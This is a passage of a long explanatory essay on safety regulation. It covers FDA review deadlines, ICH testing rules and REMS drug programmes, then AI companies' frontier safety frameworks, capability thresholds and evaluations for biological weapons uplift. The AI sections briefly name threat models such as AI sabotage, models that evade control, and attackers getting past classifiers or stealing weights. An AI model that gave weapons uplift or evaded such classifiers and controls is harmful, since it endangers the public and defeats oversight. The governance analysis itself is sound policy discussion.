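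Two things count against the possibility that risky drugs bunch at the deadline only because reviewers approve the easy drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones. First, the comparison group also includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest to review. Second, Carpenter and colleagues separately compared last-minute approvals with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the act, when there was no deadline, and the results agreed with their main finding. They acknowledged that a study of this kind can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups.

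The researchers suspected that the damage happens in the final weeks, when the FDA and the company settle the wording of the label. Government inspectors reported in 2003 that deadlines encouraged the FDA to "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that often discusses what the label should warn about. The evidence was weaker that drugs approved just before their deadlines were especially likely to miss this step, and it was statistically significant in only one of two models.

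If the researchers are right, doctors could have had some of the later black-box warnings from the start. Allowing a few more weeks to work on the label might then solve the problem, with little harm to the companies or most patients. The researchers didn't argue for abolishing the deadlines, and noted that the benefits of faster access may outweigh the harm.

### Before and after 1992

Even if last-minute approvals are riskier than others, the act might not have made drugs more dangerous overall, because it could have moved the riskier approvals to a particular month without adding more. Testing this requires comparing drugs approved before and after the act.

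*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), published in Health Affairs, compared drugs approved before and after the act. Within 16 years, 26.7 percent of drugs approved after the act had received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 percent of those approved before it. That is an increase of about a quarter, but the paper states that it could not establish the cause.

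The comparison is difficult because the FDA became better at finding problems. Suppose that 30 of every 100 drugs had a serious hidden danger both before and after 1992. If the FDA discovered 70% of these dangers in the earlier period and 90% in the later one, the recorded rate would rise from 21 to 27 per 100, almost exactly as it did, even though the drugs were no more dangerous. Patients would be safer, because doctors would know about more of the risks.

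The FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, especially after Vioxx, and the mix of drugs changed. These changes affect the 2012 study less because it compared drugs from the same era.

Earlier American approval may also have caused some of the increase, even if FDA reviewers are as careful as before. The Chamber points out that 70% of new medicines reached patients in other countries first in 1992, whereas about 70% now get their first approval in the United States. When Americans got drugs later, some dangers had already been discovered abroad, and the FDA could refuse the drug or put a warning on it from the start. Some of the increase since then may therefore be harm that used to happen to patients in other countries.

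### The life-years estimate

These harms have to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs sooner. As mentioned earlier, Philipson and colleagues estimated that the act gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most 56,000. On those figures, the benefits appear to far outweigh the harms.

But the gain is money converted into years of life, and much of that money went to the companies:

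| Who gained | Estimated gain | Equivalent at $100,000 per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | $11 to $13 billion | 110,000 to 130,000 |
| Consumers | $5 to $19 billion | 50,000 to 190,000 |
| Both together | $18 to $31 billion | 180,000 to 310,000 |

Company profits therefore make up between a third and almost three-quarters of the "life-years". Profits have some value to patients because they encourage companies to develop more drugs, but they aren't years of anyone's life. Consumers' gain alone is 50,000 to 190,000 life-years, and the low end is slightly below the worst-case loss.

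The consumers' share is also inferred from what people and their insurers spent, so a heavily advertised drug that works no better than an older one would count as a gain.

The estimate of harm is deliberately pessimistic about the drugs that companies withdrew. It counts all the deaths they might have caused as effects of the act, although some of those drugs would have reached the market anyway. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new black-box warning, which are more common than withdrawn drugs.

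The act probably did more good than harm, mainly because 56,000 is such an extreme estimate of the harm from the withdrawn drugs. The size of the net benefit is much less certain than the headline numbers make it appear. It is also little evidence about whether the FDA should approve drugs faster still, because cutting a review from 29 months to 12 mostly removes waiting, while a further cut to 6 would remove more of the actual reviewing.

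### Testing rules written with the industry

The fee act governs how long the FDA takes to review the evidence. Drug companies also help write the rules on how much evidence they must produce. They do this through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and drug makers' associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990.

Before then, a company that wanted to sell a drug in all three markets often had to repeat similar tests to suit each regulator, which wasted money, time and laboratory animals. The ICH addressed this with a common set of guidelines. Experts from the regulators and the industry draft each one together, so the industry helps shape the text even though only the regulators adopt the final version.

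Guideline E1, from 1994, covers drugs that people take long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, such as high blood pressure. It recommends testing such a drug on about 1,500 people before approval. Most can take it briefly, but 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

The rule of three, the 3/N limit that applied to the drones' safety record, also shows roughly what a trial of this size can miss. If a side effect affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of N patients has it is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if none of 1,500 patients has a certain side effect, it could still affect up to 1 person in 500.

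That still leaves room for a lot of harm once a drug becomes popular:

| True frequency of the side effect | Chance that none of 1,500 patients has it | Cases if a million people take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than one in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |

Slow-acting harms are harder to catch, because the guideline requires only 100 people to take the drug for a year. If none of them has a problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, a possibility the guideline explicitly allows for.

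The table is also too optimistic, because it holds only if doctors recognise a side effect when they see one. They are likely to do so for a rare form of liver failure, but not for a common illness such as a heart attack. Suppose that 1% of patients, or about 15 in a trial of 1,500, would have a heart attack during the trial anyway. A drug that raised the risk by a third would cause five more, a difference that chance alone often produces. Among a million patients, the same drug would cause more than 3,000 extra heart attacks.

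A bigger trial would catch more of these problems, but the number of patients needed rises quickly as side effects get rarer. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 patients, twenty times as many. While the trial ran, other patients would go without a drug that might help them. The guideline does call for larger or longer trials in some cases, such as when there is reason to expect a rare serious harm or when the drug's benefit is small.

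The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed thought the ICH had gone too far in the companies' favour. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), they argued that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify weaker toxicology tests, the safety tests done on animals before and alongside human trials. One ICH guideline, for example, set nine months as the standard length for long-term tests on animals other than rodents, although the FDA had generally wanted 12. Another let companies replace one of the two traditional long-term cancer studies in rodents with a shorter test.

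The regulators replied that they had given up only tests that rarely produced new information. For the nine-month rule, they had reviewed earlier studies for effects that appeared only late in a test, and concluded that nine months would normally be enough. European regulators had been accepting six months. If the extra months added nothing, dropping them got drugs to patients sooner and spared animals without reducing safety.

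Someone with the old studies could check that claim by counting the dangerous effects that a shorter test would have missed. But most of those studies were in the confidential files of the companies and the regulators, the two groups that had agreed on the change. Abraham and Reed could show that the required tests had become shorter and that this suited the industry, but not that it had hurt any patients.

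## Company-run safety programmes for dangerous drugs

The FDA may let a company sell a useful but dangerous drug on condition that the company controls how doctors prescribe it and how pharmacies supply it. A few companies were already running such programmes when the law that followed the Vioxx withdrawal gave the agency a general power to order them. The FDA calls them Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). By May 2023, 63 drugs or groups of drugs had one, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The FDA sets the requirements, and the manufacturer designs the programme, runs it and reports on how well it works.

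### Thalidomide

In the 1950s women took thalidomide for morning sickness. A few tablets early in pregnancy could cause a baby to be born without limbs. Health authorities traced 10,000 severe birth defects in 46 countries to the drug, according to the technology magazine Baseline. Researchers later found that it treats a painful complication of leprosy. In trials, skin lesions improved in at least 70% of patients who took it, compared with about 25% of those on a placebo, Pharmaceutical Online (1998) reported.

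The American company Celgene wanted to sell thalidomide for this use, and it needed a way to keep the drug from pregnant women. It developed the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.). An account of the programme from 1999, *S.T.E.P.S*, explains that Celgene based it partly on experience with two other dangerous drugs, isotretinoin and clozapine. Medical Algorithms lists the detailed limits. A woman who could become pregnant had to go through these steps:

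1. She registered with Celgene, as did her doctor and her pharmacy, and received a video, written material and counselling about the risk.
2. Four weeks before treatment she began using two methods of contraception at once, unless she was abstaining from sex with men.
3. She had a pregnancy test in the 24 hours before her first dose, then every week for a month, then monthly.
4. She, her doctor and her pharmacist answered questions on an automated phone line. A wrong answer put the caller through to a Celgene employee.
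5. The pharmacy supplied at most four weeks of the drug, within seven days of the prescription and with no refills.
6. If she became pregnant, she stopped taking the drug immediately. Otherwise she kept using contraception until four weeks after her last dose.

The FDA approved thalidomide in July 1998 under rules that restricted its distribution. The agency was very unlikely to approve the drug without a programme like S.T.E.P.S., so the programme almost certainly got it onto the market sooner.

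It also seems to have worked. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reviewed the records of about 124,000 patients who registered between September 1998 and the end of 2004. About 6,000 were women who could become pregnant. Of these, 72 tested positive for pregnancy, but 69 of the results were false. One woman became pregnant during treatment and miscarried, and two others had conceived before they received the drug. Even allowing for chance, the rate of pregnancies during treatment is unlikely to have been much above 1 in 1,000 women.

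The study had no comparison group, and it could count only the pregnancies that the programme detected. Celgene's task was also easier because more than 88% of thalidomide use from mid-2001 to 2004 was for cancer, and most cancer patients are too old to become pregnant.

Those figures also show how much Celgene gained. The FDA had approved the drug for a complication of leprosy, which is rare in the United States, but doctors also prescribed it for other diseases, as they may with an approved drug. Baseline put the cost of developing the system at $20 million, or about $160 for each patient registered by the end of 2004.

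Without S.T.E.P.S., patients might still have obtained thalidomide through buyers' clubs, which would not have checked for a pregnancy test. Patients were already seeking the drug for other illnesses before its approval, and the FDA's Janet Woodcock warned at a workshop, summarised in *Thalidomide*, that severe restrictions could drive them to buyers' clubs and pill-sharing.

Celgene kept the programme's purpose narrow. Around 2005 Richard Blumenthal, then attorney general of Connecticut and later one of the two senators who challenged Tesla's figures, asked the FDA to make Celgene track blood clots through S.T.E.P.S. as well. In trials of thalidomide for kidney cancer, 12 of 190 patients had died of clots. Celgene replied that it already tracked side effects outside the programme and had no plans to change the system, but would if the FDA asked.

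### A safeguard that keeps out competitors

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug must show that its version behaves in the body like the original, and it needs samples of the original to do so. Normally it can buy them from a wholesaler. If a safety programme closes the usual distribution channels, the generic company may have to ask the original's manufacturer, its future competitor, for samples.

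Some brand companies refused to supply samples to generic makers. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* describes the concern that they cited safety programmes as the reason. The Office of Senator Baldwin (2019) described another tactic, which was to refuse to let a generic maker join the brand company's safety programme. This could delay the competitor because the FDA generally wanted brand and generic versions to share one programme.

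Celgene had a further advantage because it had patented S.T.E.P.S. In 2004 it licensed the patents to four makers of isotretinoin. A company hoping to sell generic thalidomide would need an equally strict programme, but would risk infringing Celgene's patents if it copied the one the FDA had already accepted. Patents on a safety procedure can therefore work like the entry barriers Stigler described, and they become more valuable if the regulator makes the procedure compulsory.

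In June 2016, four senators from both parties introduced a bill to stop these tactics (Karst, *The CREATES Act Would Create a Cause of Action*, 2016). It became law in December 2019. A generic developer can now sue a brand company that won't sell it samples promptly and on commercially reasonable terms, and a court can order the sale and award money (Covington, *CREATES Act Becomes Law*, 2020). If the drug has a restrictive safety programme, the developer must first get the FDA's authorisation to receive the samples (Arent Fox, *Congress CREATES a New Action to Combat Drug Approval Delays*). This authorisation makes it harder for the brand company to argue that selling them would be unsafe.

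The act also changed the rule about sharing safety programmes. By September 2021, generic pomalidomide, a relative of thalidomide, had its own programme. It closely resembled the brand's, so the pregnancy precautions had evidently never required the drug to have only one seller.

The FDA used to publish a list of complaints about access to samples. It removed the list after the act passed, reasoning that developers should now take complaints to the brand company or the courts. That makes sense for the developers, but outsiders have one less way to see whether companies are still using safety programmes to block competitors.

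### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, which Roche first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne but causes birth defects. Roche and its competitors tried several voluntary programmes, but women taking the drug kept getting pregnant. The last programme, SMART, had only limited success in reducing pregnancies further, according to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* The FDA asked for a stricter programme, and the four manufacturers built iPLEDGE, which began in 2006.

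iPLEDGE works much like S.T.E.P.S. Doctors, pharmacies, wholesalers and patients all register in one database. A woman who can become pregnant needs two negative tests before treatment and another every month. She and her doctor separately enter her two methods of contraception, and the entries must match. If any step is missing, the pharmacy can't dispense the drug.

The best before-and-after comparison is *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011). It used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, for two years under SMART and two under iPLEDGE. There were 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment, and the researchers found no evidence that iPLEDGE had significantly reduced the risk. A later review, *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, misreports this as a significant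 reduction.

The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. If half the courses fell in each period, the difference would have been statistically significant only with at least 21 of the 29 exposures under SMART and at most 8 under iPLEDGE. A programme that prevented a third of the exposures would probably not have produced a significant difference.

National reports are more plentiful but harder to interpret. In 2019 Elizabeth Tkachenko and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported side effects and found 6,740 pregnancies among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017. According to the Harvard Gazette, the yearly count peaked at 768 in 2006 and stayed between 218 and 310 after 2011. These figures may overstate the fall in pregnancies, because iPLEDGE started in the peak year and its new rules may have led to more pregnancies being reported.

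Prescriptions also fell after iPLEDGE began, so some of the decline in reported pregnancies may reflect fewer women taking the drug. Arielle Nagler, a dermatologist who wrote an editorial on the study, suggested other explanations, including better contraception and doctors getting tired of filing reports, according to MDedge's *iPledge*. HCPLive reports that she also warned that fewer pregnancies would not be a success if women were having trouble getting the medicine.

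Canada's programme is a useful comparison because it is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a four-province study that found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on the definition.

| Programme | Women or courses | Fetal exposures or pregnancies | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, S.T.E.P.S. | About 6,000 women | 3 | 0.5 |
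| Isotretinoin, SMART and iPLEDGE (Kaiser) | 9,912 courses | 29 | 2.9 |
| Isotretinoin, voluntary programme (Canada) | 102,308 courses | 186 to 367 | 1.8 to 3.6 |

The studies counted pregnancies differently, so small differences between the rates mean little. But if the compulsory American system were far better than the voluntary Canadian one, the Kaiser figure should be lower, even though half of it comes from the years before iPLEDGE.

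The manufacturers' iPLEDGE registry recorded every patient, so its data could have settled more of this. But when Medical Xpress (2019) reported on Tkachenko's study, the FDA had not publicly shared the data or said whether it thought the programme had succeeded. Researchers had to work from incomplete reports.

The FDA has since decided that some of the rules are unnecessary. In February 2026 it approved changes that let doctors allow home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, according to NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026). The changes also let a woman who misses the seven-day window for collecting her prescription take another test immediately instead of waiting. They were due in August but were delayed until 15 November to allow more testing of the computer system, according to FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed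 Until November* (2026).

### Opioid training

The programme for long-acting opioid painkillers, which began in 2012, relied mainly on persuading doctors to prescribe more carefully. Manufacturers gave grants to accredited education organisations, which designed courses around messages that the FDA had written. Doctors could prescribe the drugs without taking the courses.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS) reviewed the results in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). The companies never trained even half as many prescribers as they were supposed to:

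| Company report | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| 48 months | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 60 months | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

The companies said doctors had many other opioid courses available and couldn't tell which ones belonged to the programme. This is plausible, but it would also mean that many doctors in the comparison group had similar training.

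The programme's goal was to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths. In 2015 the companies reported that harm and prescribing had both fallen. The FDA found that both had been falling since before the programme began, so it couldn't attribute the declines to the training. States were also monitoring prescriptions more closely, new prescribing standards had appeared, and some manufacturers had been undermining the safety messages with deceptive marketing.

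The FDA was partly to blame for the poor evidence. It took more than a year to tell the companies that their methods for the 2015 report were inadequate. By then the next report was due in five weeks, so the companies used much the same methods again. In 2018 the agency replaced the goal of reducing harm with that of educating prescribers. Education is much easier to measure, but measuring it doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had recommended compulsory training, but the agency kept training voluntary because it worried about burdening doctors and restricting patients' access.

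Measuring an effect was difficult but possible. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* describes a trial involving 53 clinicians and 985 patients with chronic pain. Clinicians in the intervention group received individual instruction and electronic decision tools. The trial reported reductions in opioid prescribing of 47.1% in that group and 35.8% in the control group. Without the control group, the intervention would have seemed about four times as effective as it was. It was more intensive than the manufacturers' courses, so the trial doesn't show that those courses worked. But the companies and the FDA could have made a similar comparison by introducing the courses in some areas before others.

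### Why the programmes differed

This is partly because a pregnancy is easier to count than the harm from careless prescribing. A woman is either pregnant or not, and the date of the pregnancy shows whether she was taking the drug. An overdose is harder to trace to careless prescribing because it may involve several drugs, some of them illegal, and happen years after the first prescription.

Control over supply mattered too. Women couldn't get thalidomide without a pregnancy test, whereas doctors who skipped the opioid course could keep prescribing. iPLEDGE also controlled supply, but its results were less impressive. Many more of its patients were young women, and some who said they were abstaining from sex were not. The programme's rules, listed in *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, make patients who choose abstinence acknowledge that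 about 20% of such patients are sexually active during treatment. iPLEDGE also replaced a programme that had probably already prevented some of the pregnancies that were easier to prevent.

A separate programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows that controlling supply helps only if the pharmacy checks that the patient can tolerate opioids. These drugs are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and can stop the breathing of a patient without that tolerance. From 2011 doctors, pharmacies and outpatients had to enrol. But enrolment didn't require proof of tolerance, and according to the companies' data for 2015, 42% of patients lacked it when they first received the drug. A year later the estimate was 35% to 55%.

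The programme may still have done some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, a study of Medicare prescriptions over time, found a lasting fall in the share of prescriptions going to patients without known opioid tolerance, but only a temporary one in total prescribing. In 2019 the FDA told the companies to require proof of tolerance with every outpatient prescription and to keep a registry of patients.

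Finally, the programmes differed in who held the data and what they did with it. Celgene held the thalidomide data in its own registry, but a government-supported study published the counts, including the false alarms. A university centre also ran the patient survey, according to the Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)*. When the FDA wanted to know whether doctors were switching patients between fentanyl products safely, the companies supplied a survey of whether doctors knew the dangers. They also combined figures for all the products, which could hide a problem with one of them.

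The FDA could ask companies for specific information on whether a programme worked but couldn't require it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013). Of the programmes the inspector general reviewed that year, fewer than 15% had met their goals, and half of the companies' reports were incomplete.

### Clozapine

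A programme can also work as intended and still do patients more harm than good. Clozapine treats people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, and it can reduce suicidal behaviour. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that makes patients vulnerable to fatal infections. The clozapine programme required doctors to report blood-test results before a pharmacy could supply the drug, so a missing form could interrupt a seriously ill patient's treatment.

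Psychiatrists and patients campaigned against the requirement for years. The FDA stopped expecting people to comply in February 2025 (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025) and formally removed the programme that June. It still recommends the blood tests (FDA, 2025), but pharmacies no longer have to see the results.

The agency concluded that clozapine's risk is highest in the first few months and never reaches zero, but that doctors now understand the need for testing much better than they did when it approved the drug in 1989. Its outside advisers agreed that the tests should continue and that the paperwork was no longer necessary. Patients and carers told the advisers that the programme sometimes hindered treatment.

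Companies that make clozapine may sell more of it now that its safety programme has been removed, but the FDA based the removal on 20 years of data rather than on the companies' claims. The data came from studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FDA's Sentinel system. The same records could now show whether more people are getting clozapine, whether doctors are still ordering the blood tests, and whether deaths from infection have risen.

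## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

AI developers wrote their own safety rules when their models began to look dangerous, because no US agency had power over them like the FDA's over drug companies. The FDA can order a company to run a risk programme as a condition of selling a dangerous medicine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

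A framework could influence the laws legislators were beginning to draft, or persuade them that stricter laws were unnecessary. It could not get these companies approval sooner, because they didn't need a licence to release a model.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A framework starts from a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help a science graduate produce a biological weapon. The company tests new models for signs of it. If a model has the capability, or comes too close for the company to rule it out, the company adds safeguards. Some make misuse harder, such as classifiers, which are AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model.

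| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
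| Thresholds | One for each danger, two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical Capability Levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its "Critical" level covers models that could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development.

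An AI company in effect issues its own permits, whereas a robotaxi company needs one from California. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

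All three policies make allowances for competition. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and remain more careful than the competitor. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's allowance is the most elaborate and replaced a much simpler promise.

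### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it would let a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without one of the perhaps few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic already treats its leading models as CB-1, so the open question with each release is whether the model reaches CB-2.

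Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version released in September, explains how the company assessed the model against CB-1 and CB-2. On an automated virology test, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. That score is a good reason to treat the model as CB-1, but weak evidence about whether it could help invent a new weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on experts who developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

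In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, worked out how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The model had apparently replaced some scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 concerns, though defending a crop is a different task from designing a weapon.

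For Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

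Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. If 15 working days isn't enough, 30 may not be either. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand, since each model is only a modest improvement on the last.

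Outsiders had little part in the decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the September evidence, also agreed with Anthropic, but estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one of them gave it a 0. The review found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check the conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, did examine Mythos 5.2 before its release, but it assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

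Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it launched Mythos 5. The system card says the model did not reach CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording, Mythos 5 would arguably have reached the threshold.

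The new definition may still be better than the old one, and it seems to have made little difference to users, because Anthropic gave the public version of Mythos 5 expanded biology safeguards anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many such decisions now come before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes extra warning levels to guide them.

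Crossing CB-2 wouldn't change much either. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. The more demanding measure, security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights, appears only in the column of recommendations for the whole industry. The experts' ratings therefore had less influence on the release than the elaborate testing suggests.

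### What version 3 dropped

Until 2026, Anthropic made a simpler promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, says the intention was to create a "forcing function". If a company has said publicly that it can't safely train its next model without certain protections, its staff have an urgent reason to build them.

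Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that it finished a round of tests three days late in the policy's first year. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reasoning that rushed tests are worse. The change was sensible and the three-day delay hardly mattered, but extending the interval was also a convenient response to a missed deadline. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under the "ASL-3" security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the standard had to stop. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers are more likely to get past the classifiers than to steal the weights.

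Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, was a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to do the latter on its own. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

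It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

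Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably when a pause would be most expensive and most important. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

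Anthropic's argument is plausible, and a promise it expected to break would have been worse than none. But Anthropic earns more by continuing than by pausing. Its competitors could all make the same argument, and if they did, no company would pause. Anthropic responds that outside bodies should set and enforce the rules for all leading developers, so one test of its sincerity is whether it supports laws that would do this.

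Version 3 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and the protections around them. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. GovAI thinks the reports improve transparency, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

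However, Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly the main reason. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

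In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. When METR tested the model in September, with less information, it was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The company therefore decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and that decision partly determines whether outsiders must review its reasoning.

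### Scoring the promises

Most companies made promises to governments before they had safety frameworks. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reports on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The original commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

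*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

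The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't build models. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a yes-or-no score loses detail, and the companies might have done much of this without the commitments. The study is better evidence that the public couldn't check whether the companies kept their promises than that the companies broke them.

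At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Twelve companies then published frameworks. A separate group of researchers scored these on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

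Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%.

The frameworks scored low partly because they were judged against methods that aviation has had decades to develop. The scores also depend on how much weight the researchers gave each criterion. And the researchers scored documents, so a company with excellent engineers but a vague framework would do badly. Vagueness is still a fault in a public commitment. The researchers found that the frameworks made it hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

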